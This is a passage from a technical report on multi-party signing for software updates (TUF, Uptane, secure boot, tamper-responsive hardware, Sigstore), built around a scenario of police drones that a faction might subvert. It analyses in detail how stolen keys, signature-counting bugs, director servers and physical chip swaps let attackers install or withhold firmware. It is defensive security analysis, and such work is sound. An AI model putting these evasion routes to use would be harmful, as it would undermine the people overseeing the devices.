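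The targets role can also delegate, letting another set of keys sign for files whose names match a pattern. The police could let any two of three senior analysts sign for files under "watchlists/", while the manufacturer signs for those under "firmware/". The analysts could then approve a new watch list several times a day without being able to change the firmware. TUF works with any kind of file, so it can also carry system prompts and alert settings, provided that the drone loads them only through TUF.

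For the police drones, suppose that all five key holders have a root key. The manufacturer, the police and the inspectorate also have separate targets keys. A shortened root file might look like this:

```
{ "signed": {
    "_type": "root",
    "version": 7,
    "expires": "2027-12-01T00:00:00Z",
    "keys": { "a1": {...}, "b2": {...}, ... },
    "roles": {
      "root":      { "keyids": ["a1","b2","c3","d4","e5"], "threshold": 3 },
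      "targets":   { "keyids": ["f6","07","18"], "threshold": 2 },
      "snapshot":  { "keyids": ["29"], "threshold": 1 },
      "timestamp": { "keyids": ["3a"], "threshold": 1 } } },
  "signatures": [
    { "keyid": "a1", "sig": "..." },
    { "keyid": "b2", "sig": "..." },
    { "keyid": "d4", "sig": "..." } ] }
```

Each real key identifier is a SHA-256 hash of the public key, 64 characters long. The Update Framework's specification recommends formats for RSA, Ed25519 and ECDSA keys but lets adopters define others, so the holders could use ML-DSA.

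### What the drone checks, in order

The drone leaves the factory with a trusted copy of the root file. When it looks for updates, it notes the time, which it will use for every expiry check, and then works through the roles:

1. **Root.** If it has version 7, it asks for version 8. Enough of version 7's root keys must have signed the new file, and so must enough of version 8's. The drone repeats this for version 9 and so on until it finds no newer file. The last one must not have expired.
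2. **Timestamp.** The file needs a valid signature, a future expiry date and a higher version number than the last one. If the number is the same, nothing has changed and the drone stops.
3. **Snapshot.** The file must match the timestamp file, carry a valid signature and be in date. The drone rejects it if it drops a targets file that the previous snapshot listed, or gives one a lower version number.
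4. **Targets.** The file must match the snapshot, carry two of the three signatures and be in date. If it doesn't list the file the drone wants, the drone searches the delegated roles in order.
5. **The update itself.** The drone downloads no more bytes than the targets file allows and compares the hash. Only then does it pass the update to the installer.

An attacker with both online keys might raise the version numbers so high that every later genuine file looks old. The root holders can repair this by naming new online keys, because a drone deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when it sees that change. The expiry checks depend on the drone's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can make the drone accept expired metadata.

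### Changing the root holders

In the specification's example, the first root file has a threshold of two and the second a threshold of three. The second file needs signatures from at least two of the old keys and at least three of the new ones. One signature can count towards both totals if its key is listed in both files.

Suppose the drones' key holders want to replace the university laboratory with another one. The manufacturer, the inspectorate and the court-appointed engineer can do it by themselves, because all three are on both the old and new lists. If they also raise the threshold to four, they need a fourth signature from the new list. Meeting the old threshold authorizes the change, while meeting the new one confirms that enough of the new holders can use their keys. This makes a copying mistake less likely to leave the drones with a root file that nobody can replace.

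A drone that has spent two years in a warehouse can still reach the current root file, even though its own copy has expired, because it downloads every root file in sequence. But it also still trusts the old holders' keys. Anyone who collects three of those discarded keys can sign a false version 8 that the drone will accept, so holders should destroy old keys when they retire them.

TUF has no equivalent of DNSSEC's 30-day wait. Three holders could sign one file that removes the other two and gives the signers every role, and each drone would accept it at its next check. A manufacturer that wants a delay has to build it into the drone's software.

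### What a thief gets from each role

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after stealing enough keys to meet a role's threshold. The table below follows their analysis but uses "snapshot" for the role they called "release". It assumes that metadata expires after a day for the online roles and after a year for the others. The column for older software applies the version checks in the current specification.

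| Stolen roles | Install malicious software | Reinstall older software | Freeze on the current version | Mix files from different releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | No | About a day | No |
| Snapshot, targets or both | No | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and targets | No | No | About a day | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | No | Up to a year | Yes |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Yes | Up to a year | Yes |
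| Root | Yes | Yes | No limit | Yes |

A new drone is an exception. It has no stored version numbers to check against, so someone with both online keys can give it any earlier release whose targets file has not expired.

Theft of the targets keys is usually more dangerous than the table suggests. Many servers automatically sign a new snapshot and timestamp whenever a valid targets file arrives, so a thief who has two targets keys and can upload a file to such a server does not need the online keys. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automation can leave the targets role with essentially full responsibility for what devices install.

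The current specification makes another attack possible because it lets the snapshot file list a targets file's version number without its hash. An attacker who has two targets keys and controls the drone's connection could then sign a malicious targets file with the same version number as the genuine one. A drone that had not yet downloaded the genuine file would accept it. The drones' snapshot files should therefore always include the hashes.

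### An attack on the police drones

Suppose an intruder takes over the update server and gets both online keys. He can't install anything new on the drones, but he can keep a security fix from reaching them. Every day he signs a fresh timestamp and snapshot that point to the old targets file, so the drones' update checks find nothing new. He can keep doing this until the targets file expires, which may be most of a year away.

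The root holders can name new online keys, but the intruder can withhold the new root file for as long as he controls the server. A shorter expiry for the targets file, such as a month, would help. The drones would then report a problem within a month, but two of the three holders would have to sign the file again every month even if nothing had changed. If they refused, new updates would stop. TUF leaves the response to expired metadata to the drone's other software, so the manufacturer has to decide in advance whether the drone may still fly.

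Next the intruder steals a targets key. He still cannot install software. With a second targets key, he can install whatever he likes.

Assuming, as before, a 5% chance of theft per key, an attacker has a 0.73% chance of getting two of the three targets keys and a 0.12% chance of getting three of the five root keys. If he can also get past the online keys, as a faction that runs the update server already can, he has about a 0.84% chance of being able to install malicious software. This is seven times the risk that the 3-of-5 rule seemed to allow.

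A designer who wants three of five organisations to approve every update has to set that threshold for targets as well as for root. Giving all five a targets key and requiring three signatures reduces the risk to about 0.23%, but three organisations then have to sign every release. Samuel and colleagues thought that even 2 of 2 for root and targets would be a useful start for a small project, and that single keys would be enough for the online roles. They also warned that a small organisation with too many keys will tend to store them together, where they protect no better than a single key.

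### Requiring several bodies to agree

A plain threshold requires a set number of signatures, regardless of who holds the keys. Suppose the vendor, the inspectorate and the interior ministry must all approve the drones' firmware. Each has three officials with keys, and any two of them can approve on its behalf. Full approval therefore takes six signatures from the nine keys, but a 6-of-9 threshold would let the vendor and the inspectorate supply all six without the ministry.

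TUF's ordinary delegation does not solve this. The targets role can name several roles for the same file, but the drone accepts the first one that lists it, so any of them can be enough. Kuppusamy, Awwad and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-role delegations*, proposed a way to require agreement. The proposal is the third TUF Augmentation Proposal, or TAP 3. For the drones, the central part would be:

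```
"paths": ["firmware/*"],
"terminating": true,
"min_roles_in_agreement": 3,
"roleinfo": [
  { "rolename": "vendor",       "keyids": [...], "threshold": 2 },
  { "rolename": "inspectorate", "keyids": [...], "threshold": 2 },
  { "rolename": "ministry",     "keyids": [...], "threshold": 2 } ]
```

Each organisation signs its own file, and the drone installs the firmware only if all three files list the same hash and length. The delegation is marked "terminating", so the drone doesn't search elsewhere if the files don't match. With a minimum of three, two officials in the ministry can block any update, including a repair. Lowering the minimum to two would let any two organisations approve an update, so no single organisation could veto it.

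If the minimum is half the number of roles or fewer, two groups of roles could approve different files for the same update. Kuppusamy and colleagues resolve this by having the device follow the role that comes first in the list. They also require the device to stop if any role's file is missing, since an attacker could otherwise change the result by withholding a file.

The targets role can also bypass this rule, because it keeps its own authority when it delegates and the drone checks the targets file first. Two targets holders could list firmware directly in the targets file, or sign a new version of that file that omits the delegation, without the three organisations' agreement. The targets role therefore needs a signing rule at least as strict as the delegation's.

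Ten years later, TAP 3 is still not part of the specification. Its status is "Accepted", which *TAP Purpose and Guidelines* (Kuppusamy, DeLong and colleagues, 2016) defines as ready for integration. A proposal becomes "Final" once it is in both the specification and the reference code. Version 1 of the specification includes four other proposals. In May 2021, the maintainers deleted some leftover wording about multi-role delegation (*Remove multi-role vestigial*, joshuagl, 2021). TAP 3 changes the file format in a way that existing software cannot read.

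The main implementations follow version 1. The Update Framework's reference library, python-tuf, was written for specification 1.0.31 as of its release 5.1. The source code of Amazon's library, tough, has a comment that TAP 3 is "not yet supported", and Docs.rs' *tough 0.22.0* shows that the comment was still there in this year's release. (The same comment lists ordinary delegated roles as unsupported, which is out of date, since that release fixed a bug in them.)

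A drone maker who wants this rule now has two other options. One is to give each organisation a single targets key and require signatures from all three. Each organisation can split its key among its officials with FROST, so that any two of them can produce its signature. The drone would receive three ordinary Ed25519 signatures and need no new code. This puts the rule in the targets role, where no higher targets file can override it. The root holders could still override it, so they need an equally strict rule. An inspector could see that the ministry had approved, but not which officials had.

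The other option is TAP 4, under which each organisation runs a separate repository with its own root keys, and the device requires several repositories to agree. go-tuf, a library in the Go programming language, includes an example. In that example, the device gets the list of repositories and their root files from yet another repository, so whoever controls that one can change whose agreement counts. The code is also immature. Go's *Path traversal in TAP 4 multirepo client allows arbitrary file write* (2026) records a flaw, fixed in version 2.4.1, in which a repository's name could make the client write files where it shouldn't.

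### Who uses TUF

TUF is used mostly for servers and developers' tools. According to VMware (2020), two operating systems, Amazon's Bottlerocket and Google's Fuchsia, use it for their updates. Sigstore uses TUF to distribute its trusted keys, and Uptane adapts TUF for cars, whose small computers may be too weak to check everything themselves.

Python's public package library, PyPI, has moved more slowly. The Python community accepted a plan to use TUF in February 2020, and the Python Software Foundation streamed a key ceremony that October. The Update Framework's *News* lists no PyPI launch since then.

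European regulators may bring the same ideas to many more manufacturers. In May 2026 the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA (2026), published a draft advisory on secure update mechanisms. According to OpenSSF's *Updates from Europe* (2026), the advisory is for small and medium-sized manufacturers, and the consultation ran until 10 July. TUF's maintainers describe its recommendations as consistent with TUF and Uptane, but the advisory is only guidance, and manufacturers can follow much of it without adopting either.

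### When the software miscounts

A threshold works only if the device counts signatures correctly, and the three libraries named above have had at least six flaws in how they count them since 2020.

The most common mistake is to count signatures instead of distinct keys. GitHub (2020) describes how python-tuf counted every signature from the same key towards the threshold, so one key holder could meet it alone by signing several times. Version 0.12.2 fixed this. An engineer on Google's Fuchsia team reported the same flaw in the Rust library tough, and RustSec lists version 0.7.1 as the fix.

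Both projects later repeated the mistake. In python-tuf, it was in the check that a new root file meets its own threshold. GitLab's *Python-TUF vulnerable to incorrect threshold signature computation for new root metadata* (2022) calls a practical attack "amazingly unlikely", which seems fair, because the holders of the old keys would still have had to approve the file. The second flaw in tough was more serious because it let anyone with one valid key for a delegated role approve files for that role, according to GitHub's *awslabs/tough Delegated Roles have a Signature Threshold Bypass* (2026). AWS's *Issues in tough library and tuftool CLI utility* (24 April 2026) lists every version before 0.22.0 as affected. GitLab's *Advisories for Cargo/Tough package* adds that tough failed to check the expiry, hash and length of delegated metadata.

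In 2022, the go-tuf library would count one key twice if the root file listed it under two identifiers. In Miggo's example, Bob lists Alice's key so that one signature counts as two. An attacker first had to get the doubled key into trusted metadata, which itself requires a threshold of signatures. The specification guards against double counting by requiring the device to compute each identifier from the key.

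The other go-tuf flaw became public in January 2026. The library did not check that the threshold was at least one, so if a root file set it to zero, a file with no signatures passed. GitHub's *go-tuf improperly validates the configured threshold for delegations* (2026) notes that a negative number had the same effect. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-23992 Detail* (2026), the flaw was in every version from 2.0.0 until 2.3.1. An attack or a typing error first had to put the invalid threshold into the metadata, but then anyone who could alter the files in transit could exploit it.

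A flaw in how a device counts signatures can leave it less secure than if it had trusted a single key. If the drones count repeated signatures from one key separately, an attacker can meet a 3-of-5 threshold with any one of the five keys. With a 5% chance of theft per key, the risk of a forged approval rises from 0.12% to 23%, compared with 5% for a single trusted key. All the drones would probably run the same library, so one flaw would affect the whole fleet.

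The police can test a drone for these mistakes before they buy it. They can give it an update that one holder has signed three times, another whose root file lists one key under two identifiers, and others with thresholds of zero and minus one. The drone should refuse them all. The police should repeat the tests after every update to the checking code, since the same kind of error recurred in both tough and python-tuf.

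### Thresholds of one

The specification allows a threshold of one for every role, and some operators choose it. Thomson Reuters (2026) publishes the signing status of a TUF repository. In June 2026 its root and targets roles each needed one signature, and the same person signed for both. The snapshot and timestamp roles used online keys. The repository's metadata still expires and the company can still replace its keys, but one coerced or careless person can approve any file. That may be reasonable for a low-stakes service, but it would be a poor choice for armed drones.

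Setting different thresholds for different roles can be more misleading, because root signers can replace the targets keys and change how many must sign. Foundries.io sells an update service for connected devices, and its command manual, *fioctl keys tuf updates set-threshold*, gives a default threshold of two for production targets and one for root. With these defaults, someone with one root key can name new targets keys and set their threshold to one, though a customer might conclude that every production update needs two people.

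## Making the device enforce the rule: Uptane and secure hardware

A threshold works only if the device checks it. A root file can require three signatures, but a computer that never reads the root file will install any update it receives. Vehicles may contain many such computers. *Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (Hagen, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports that a connected car has more than 100 computers, called electronic control units, each of which controls a function such as braking or locking the doors. A patrol drone has fewer, but still has separate computers for the radio, flight controls, camera and motors.

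### Why vehicles needed more than TUF

TUF assumes a device that can download several metadata files, check a few signatures and tell the time. The weakest control units can reasonably check only one signature per update, and some lack the storage to keep their old software while the new software arrives. They often have no accurate clock, so they can't tell whether metadata has expired. Uptane advises against taking the time from GPS, because attackers commonly fake the civilian signal. This matters for drones because they already use GPS to navigate, which makes it the obvious source of time.

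Another weakness is that the networks inside cars have no built-in security, according to Lorch, Larraz and colleagues in *A Comprehensive, Automated Security Analysis of the Uptane Automotive Over-the-Air Update Framework*. One hacked control unit can therefore send messages that seem to come from another.

Two cars of the same model may also have brakes from different suppliers, and new brake software may work only with a particular version of the engine software. Somebody has to choose a compatible set of software for each vehicle, and TUF has no role for that.

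The current Uptane standard, version 2.1.0, covers cars, trucks and motorcycles. Uptane also mentions military ground vehicles and autonomous aircraft as possible uses.

### Two repositories that must agree

Uptane splits the server side into two repositories, each with its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles.

The image repository lists all the approved images, each of which is the software for one control unit. People run this repository and might change it only every two weeks or every month, so they can approve images with offline keys. Uptane suggests thresholds such as 5 of 8 for its root role and 3 of 4 for its targets role.

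The director repository decides which vehicle gets which image. It is an automated server with a private database of every vehicle and its control units. It signs a separate list of instructions for each vehicle on request, so its targets key has to be online. A threshold would add nothing, because anyone who takes over the server can use every key on it. Only the director's root keys stay offline.

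A vehicle installs an image only if both repositories list it. This is a 2-of-2 rule, and the image repository can have a stricter threshold of its own. Uptane has adopted the multi-role delegations that the TUF specification still lacks, though a buyer should test whether the supplier's software supports them.

### One update, step by step

Suppose the radio computer in a police drone is the "primary", the unit that talks to the servers on behalf of the others. An update goes like this:

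1. Each control unit reports the name and hash of its current software, the latest time it knows and a number that changes every cycle, so that nobody can replay an old report. It signs the report with its own key. The primary combines the reports into a manifest, signs it and sends it to the director.
2. The director looks the drone up in its database, checks the signatures and looks for missing units. It works out which images the drone should have and signs a fresh list that assigns them to units by serial number.
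3. The primary gets the time from a secure source and checks the director's metadata. If the list contains anything new, it checks the image repository's metadata too.
4. The primary compares the two. The name, length and hash of each image must match. So must the hardware model and the release counter, if the manufacturer includes them as Uptane recommends. The release counter lets a unit reject software older than what it already has.
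5. The primary passes the metadata and images to the other units. They run their own checks, install the images and report back.

In full verification, a unit makes the whole comparison itself. The primary must do this, and the other units should if they can. A weak unit may instead perform partial verification, checking only the time and the director's signed list. It never receives the image repository's approval, so it relies on the primary to check it.

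Partial verification also makes a stolen key hard to replace. These units do not normally process root files, so they have no secure way to stop trusting an old director key. After a theft, Uptane recommends bringing the vehicles in and updating them by hand.

### What an attacker can do with each repository

| What the attacker has | Units with full verification | Units with partial verification |
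|---|---|---|
| The director and its online keys | Withhold updates; install approved images that don't work together. Also install old images, or ones for another model, if the metadata lacks release counters or hardware identifiers | The same, plus any software at all if the attacker can also send messages on the vehicle's internal network |
| The image repository and the keys that approve images | Block updates; install malicious software only if the director orders it | The same |
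| Both servers, but none of the offline keys | Much the same as with the director alone | Much the same as with the director alone |
| Both servers and the keys that approve images | Install any software | Install any software |

The second row is less certain than the others because two passages in Uptane's deployment guide disagree. According to one, an attacker who can publish malicious images still needs the director to get them installed. According to the other, compromising the image repository is enough. Which is right probably depends on where the director gets its hashes. If it automatically copies new entries from the image repository, even an uncompromised director will instruct the device to install the malicious image.

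The two-repository design helps most against outsiders. Suppose an outsider has a 5% chance of taking over the director. With 3-of-5 thresholds for both targets and root, the chance of getting a malicious image approved was about 0.23%. If these two events are independent, the outsider has about a 0.01% chance of achieving both. For a faction that already runs the director, the risk stays at 0.23%, and on units with partial verification the faction may not need the image keys at all.

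### What formal analysis has found

In 2024 Lorch and colleagues used software to search version 2.1 of Uptane for flaws. They wrote a mathematical model of the protocol and listed eight properties it should have, such as never accepting an attacker's software. They checked each property in nine situations, from no attacker to one who had tapped the vehicle's internal network and stolen signing keys from both repositories. They focused on units that perform only partial verification. The search finished for 69 of the 72 combinations of property and situation. It found all five previously known flaws and six new ones, which Uptane's standards body acknowledged.

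One of the flaws is that the standard does not clearly specify what a unit should do if it receives no valid time, although it requires the unit to stop if a signature fails. If the unit keeps using its last known time, it will go on accepting old metadata. An attacker can then hold it on software with a known vulnerability by blocking the time messages, without stealing a key. Version 2.1.0 still leaves this open, so a drone maker has to decide how its units respond. Refusing updates until a valid time arrives would be safer against this attack, but it would let someone who jams the time signal block repairs.

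Lorch and colleagues also found that an attacker inside the vehicle's network needs only the director's keys to install malicious software on a unit that uses partial verification. An earlier analysis had assumed that the attacker would also need the image repository's keys.

A sound design can still be implemented insecurely. Hagen and colleagues describe tests of Uptane's reference software from 2023, in which some attacks worked when developers left out defences such as expiry checks. In their own study, they used a proof tool on UniSUF, a different update framework for vehicles, and found that it met its requirements for authenticity and freshness. They argued by hand that its updates eventually finish.

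SBA Research's *SWUpdate Untrusted Script Execution via Signed Update TOCTOU* describes a recent example from outside the car industry. Before version 2026.05, SWUpdate, an update program for Linux devices, left a gap between checking data and using it. An attacker with an ordinary account on the device could exploit the gap to install untrusted content through a correctly signed update, so requiring more signatures would not have prevented the attack.

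### How widely manufacturers use it

*zk-ScalHard* (2026), a proposal for making vehicle updates scale better, calls Uptane the current industry standard. The Uptane project gives no count of vehicles, but on its adoption page it expects decisions by several major carmakers, most of them unnamed, to put Uptane in "millions of vehicles". Automotive Grade Linux, a shared operating system for cars, includes Uptane.

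The same page mentions a company that removes the Uptane checks from its version of the client for customers who want TUF without the extra complexity. A police force therefore can't rely on the word "Uptane" in a sales brochure. It should give a drone an image that only one repository has approved and see whether the drone refuses it.

*zk-ScalHard* also points to the load on the director, which has to verify 100 signed reports each time a car with 100 control units checks in. This may be a burden for a carmaker with millions of customers, but it hardly matters for a police force. A thousand drones with ten units each, checking in once an hour, would send fewer than three signatures a second.

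### If the faction runs the director

Uptane's division of work suits police drones fairly well. The five key holders could run the image repository and approve software, while the police could run the director and decide which drones receive it. Uptane describes a similar arrangement for fleet owners, including the military, in which the manufacturer keeps the image repository and the owner runs the director.

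If the police director belonged to a faction, it could not make a unit with full verification run software that the holders never approved, but it would still have several other options.

The director could misuse approved software. If the holders once approved a test version without geographic limits for use at a single airfield, the director could assign that version to any drone of the same model. It could also bring back a version from before the holders required an officer to confirm each pursuit, if the release counter had not gone up since. To prevent this, the holders should raise the counter whenever they add a safeguard, delete old versions from the approved list and give test aircraft a separate hardware identifier.

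The faction could change settings instead of software. Uptane lets the director attach custom instructions to its list, such as a flag that turns on a navigation feature in one unit, and the image repository does not normally approve these. If a similar flag could turn off a safeguard, the faction would not need a new image. Uptane recommends putting instructions that affect security in the image repository, and the drones should ignore any that arrive another way.

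The director could also prevent the drones from detecting a change in the key holders. When the director's list contains nothing new, a drone normally doesn't fetch the image repository's root file. If the holders had just revoked a stolen key, the drone would go on trusting it until the director ordered an update. Uptane allows manufacturers to make vehicles check that root file anyway, and this should be compulsory for armed or police machines. The police also shouldn't run the time server, because the expiry checks depend on it.

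Finally, the director gives each drone its own list, so a faction could use it to put the test version on forty drones belonging to a loyal squad, leave the rest unchanged, and restore the normal version before an inspection.

Uptane offers a stricter arrangement with two directors, one run by the manufacturer and one by the fleet owner. Both directors and the image repository must agree. For the drones, the inspectorate could run the second director, so the police could not choose versions alone. But either director could then block every update, and a unit with partial verification could follow only one of them.

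All of this depends on a small file in the primary listing the repositories that must agree on an update. If the manufacturer leaves this file writable, the owner can replace it and the root file, and the drone will then accept updates approved by the owner's repositories alone. Uptane's standard does not cover physical tampering or the security of programming through a vehicle's diagnostic port, so the hardware has to protect against both.

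### Secure boot and fuses

The program that checks updates is itself software, so something has to check that nobody has replaced it. Most recent chips do this with secure boot. When the power comes on, the chip runs a short program from read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture. That program checks the signature on the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader checks the operating system, and the operating system starts the update program.

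The read-only program needs a trust anchor that software cannot overwrite. Chip makers often put it in fuses, which are tiny elements that the factory can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. A set of 256 fuses can hold the SHA-256 hash of a public key. The full key arrives with the bootloader, and the chip hashes it and compares the result with the fuses. The hash could instead cover a list of five keys and a threshold of three, so a three-of-five rule would need no more fuses than a single key. However, the read-only program would have to check several signatures, and many chips check only one.

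Fuses can also prevent a return to old software. Each time the manufacturer fixes a security hole that must stay fixed, the chip burns one more fuse, and nobody can reset this count from a server. Once four fuses are burnt, the chip refuses any bootloader numbered below four. A chip with 32 fuses for this purpose allows 32 such fixes in the drone's life.

The first check limits the strength of all the others. Suppose the update program requires three of five signatures, but the fuses hold the hash of a key that only the manufacturer holds. The manufacturer can sign a new bootloader, which can start a new update program that requires no signatures. The manufacturer's key can therefore override the five holders, just as TUF's root role can override its targets role.

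There are three ways to close this gap. The drone maker can choose a chip that counts signatures in its first check. The holders can split the boot key and produce a threshold signature of the kind the chip already accepts. Or the factory can lock the bootloader permanently, but then nobody can fix a bug in it.

### Firmware that needs several signatures

Caliptra is an open design for a security block inside data-centre chips, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Its read-only code enforces a 2-of-2 rule in the first check by verifying one signature from the chip's vendor and one from its owner before running new firmware. The owner's signature adds little protection unless the chip has been given a hash of the owner's public key by the owner, because it otherwise has nothing to compare that key with. On the headquarters server that runs the police language model, neither the vendor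 nor the police could change the protected firmware alone under such a rule. Together, they could install anything without approval from the inspectorate or the court.

Even cheap chips can enforce a signing threshold. Tolkachev's *Multi-Party Firmware Signing for Projects with Shared Release Authority* presents an open-source bootloader that requires M of N signatures and runs on the STM32F4, a common small microcontroller without special security hardware. The bootloader reads updates from a memory card, so it also works for devices that never go online.

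A listener asked what would stop firmware approved by two maintainers from rewriting the chip's memory, including the bootloader and its keys. Tolkachev replied that nothing could fully prevent this on that chip, because the bootloader can switch on write protection but malicious firmware with enough privileges can switch it off. The scheme relied on the keyholders wanting to keep the product secure and not fighting each other.

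That assumption fails when one of the holders may be a faction. Suppose the faction once persuades three of the five holders to approve a malicious update, perhaps by hiding what it does. The update replaces the drone's list of keys with the faction's own. From then on, the drone needs no approval from the other holders and rejects their repairs as unsigned. To prevent this, the chip needs memory that only the boot code can write to and that then stays locked against writing until the next restart. Tolkachev agreed that defending against malicious firmware takes this kind of hardware support.

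A device can also check more than signatures. Tacchella, Beozzo and colleagues (2026), in *Firmware Secure Updates Meet Formal Verification*, attach mathematical proofs to an update, and the device rejects the update if any proof fails. One kind of proof shows that the update keeps its settings within fixed limits. Another shows that it keeps all existing paths through the program, though it may add new ones. A device too weak to check the proofs can have a trusted server check them.

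With such a proof, three corrupt signatures would not be enough to break the limit it covers. The proof would offer less protection with an AI model. Retraining a face-matching model can change whom it picks out without changing the program that runs it, so a proof about paths through the program would still pass.

### What the owner can do with a screwdriver

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that secure boot makes firmware harder to subvert than ordinary software but does not fully resist physical attack. Police and armed forces are unusually well placed to attempt such an attack because they own the machines, keep them for years, and have workshops, spare parts and technicians. They may also be able to order the manufacturer to help.

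An owner in this position can replace hardware instead of breaking the cryptography. Nobody can restore a burnt fuse, but a technician can swap the chip for one that contains the owner's key, or replace the whole flight computer, since the motors respond to whichever computer is connected to them. A well-equipped laboratory may also be able to disturb a chip so that it skips a check, or read secrets out of it. Better chips make these laboratory attacks slower and more expensive.

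Physical replacement still has a big drawback for a faction because it has to be done drone by drone. If converting a drone takes four hours, 500 drones take 2,000 hours, or 25 working days for ten technicians. That gives many people a chance to notice and object, whereas a signed update could reach the same fleet overnight. But as Forethought pointed out in its report on coups, a plotter may need only a small part of the force. The same ten technicians could convert 50 drones in two and a half days.

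Outsiders can make replacement easier to detect. Each control unit signs its reports with its own key, and a new chip will not have the old one's key. In Uptane, the director compares these keys with its database, but police who run the director could edit that database. The inspectorate should therefore keep its own list of keys from the factory and collect signed reports directly from the drones. It also needs to be told about ordinary repairs, or it will soon have too many false alarms to investigate.

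### Enclosures that react to tampering

Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG, a hardware design that would let governments or companies make verifiable promises about how they use AI chips, even though they own the chips and could tamper with them. A "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip and can stop it from breaking agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects both from interference. The processor accepts new rules only if enough of the parties named in advance approve, which makes it a threshold scheme in hardware. As with TUF's root role, an update can also change who must approve later updates.

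Enclosures can be tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-evident enclosure, like the numbered bags at the DNSSEC ceremonies, shows that somebody has opened it. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient against an opponent who wants to cheat in secret. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion and permanently disables the chip before the intruder can extract its keys or get around the rules. It is meant for an opponent who doesn't mind getting caught.

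A faction in the middle of a coup is that second kind of opponent, because an inspector who finds a broken seal next month can't stop the drones from flying tonight. Tamper evidence is still useful during the preparations, when the plotters need secrecy, but drones that may be used in a coup need tamper-responsive hardware.

Tamper response has drawbacks. Drones crash, overheat and need new parts, and a sensor that responds to a hard landing as it would to a drill will destroy working equipment. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate and support for maintenance among their requirements. Someone must also be able to authorize opening the enclosure for legitimate work, but if the police workshop can do so alone, the enclosure does not restrain the police. The enclosure must also contain a part the drone cannot fly without. If it protects only the AI chip, a faction can replace the chip.

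For now, flexHEG is a research plan for data-centre chips. It would suit the headquarters server better than a drone, though it could not stop a faction from renting a different server. Petrie and Aarne wanted it ready for large-scale use by 2027. But they estimated that, once a manufacturer began work on building it into its chips, protected chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the others in frontier AI development. Adding the parts to existing chips would be faster, but the parts might be easier for attackers to remove. A police force that is still writing the specification for its next drones can avoid some of that delay by asking for a locked key list, a first check that counts signatures and a tamper-responsive flight computer before the manufacturer settles the design.

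## Signing each release in public: Sigstore and transparency logs

A drone with a locked key list and a tamper-responsive computer will still install any software that enough key holders sign, including a version they signed in secret for one squad. A public record of signatures would let other people discover that version. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, keeps such a record, though it was created because developers are bad at looking after keys.

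A traditional signing key lasts for years. A volunteer who maintains a small program has to store the private key safely, tell users which public key is genuine, and warn them if somebody steals the private key. Sigstore lets the volunteer sign with an account they already have. This approach is called *identity-based* signing, and *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) compares five systems that use it. These systems replace the long-lived key with a certificate that expires almost at once, so there is little to lose or steal.

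### One signature, step by step

Suppose Alice, an engineer at the drone manufacturer, signs new firmware with Cosign, Sigstore's signing program.

1. Cosign creates a key pair in the computer's memory and never writes the private key to disk.
2. Alice logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which gives Cosign a signed token stating who she is.
3. Cosign sends the token and the new public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token, records the certificate in a public log and issues it. The certificate ties the public key to Alice's email address and lasts ten minutes.
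4. Cosign signs the hash of the firmware and throws the private key away.
5. Cosign sends the hash, signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor adds them and returns a proof that they are in the log.

By the time a drone checks the firmware, Alice's ten-minute certificate has expired, so the drone needs evidence that she signed while it was valid. Rekor used to supply the time itself. In version 2, released in October 2025, a separate service signs the timestamp, according to Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA*.

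The drone (or a server acting for it) then checks that

- the certificate came from Fulcio and names both Alice and the identity provider she was supposed to use
- Fulcio's log contains the certificate
- the signature matches the firmware
- the timestamp falls within the certificate's ten minutes
- Rekor contains the signature.

According to Sigstore's *Threat Model*, this establishes only that somebody logged in as Alice at that time and signed this file. That person may have stolen her password.

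### Sigstore's own key holders

To make those checks, the drone needs genuine public keys for Fulcio and Rekor. Sigstore distributes them through a TUF repository, which is where it uses a threshold. Five people each have a root key on a YubiKey, a small USB hardware token, and three of them must sign any change. The same five keys also serve the targets role, which limits the number of offline keys, according to Sigstore's *root-signing*. Sharing the keys also keeps the risk of theft in the earlier example at 0.12%, whereas two separate sets of five would raise it to 0.23%. Keys on Google's cloud service sign the snapshot and timestamp files automatically.

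The holders created their first keys during a livestream on 18 June 2021. Sigstore counted more than 80 viewers, dozens of whom checked each step. CNCF hosted the event on its online channel, and its *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* names the first holders: Luke Hinds and Bob Callaway of Red Hat, Dan Lorenc of Google, Marina Moore of New York University and Santiago Torres-Arias of Purdue University. The two Red Hat holders and any one of the others could have provided three signatures.

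The plan was to replace holders continuously, with an average term of about a year and a half, but that has not happened. Joshua Lock replaced Hinds in July 2022, and the other four were still holders in March 2024, when all five signed a new root file. By then two of them had changed jobs. In Sigstore's *Merge ceremony branch ceremony/2024-03-12 into main* (2024), Callaway signs from a Google address, Lorenc from the security company Chainguard and Torres-Arias from Purdue, while Moore and Lock use addresses that don't show an employer. If all five have different employers, it would now take three organisations to change the root. The holders may have changed since 2024, but Sigstore's *Our foundations of trust* still gives their number as five.

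Sigstore has replaced its livestreamed ceremony with TUF-on-CI, a tool that manages TUF signing through GitHub. Kukkonen (2024), a Google engineer who helps maintain TUF-on-CI, dates the switch to the year before November 2024 and mentions several earlier incidents in which Sigstore's root files did not work with users' software. For one update, Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* warned that versions of Cosign older than 2.2.0 could not load the new root.

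Sigstore's key holders now sign two or three times a year, plus emergencies, according to their manual. Each reads the proposed change on GitHub, checks that it is sensible, signs with a YubiKey at their own computer and uploads the signature. They must take the YubiKey on long trips or warn the others. Unlike the DNSSEC root's crypto officers, they keep the signing hardware themselves, so no host organisation can drill open a box and sign without them. However, the tool does not require multiple signers. Thomson Reuters also uses it for a repository where one person signs for both root and targets.

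### An ordinary release needs one login

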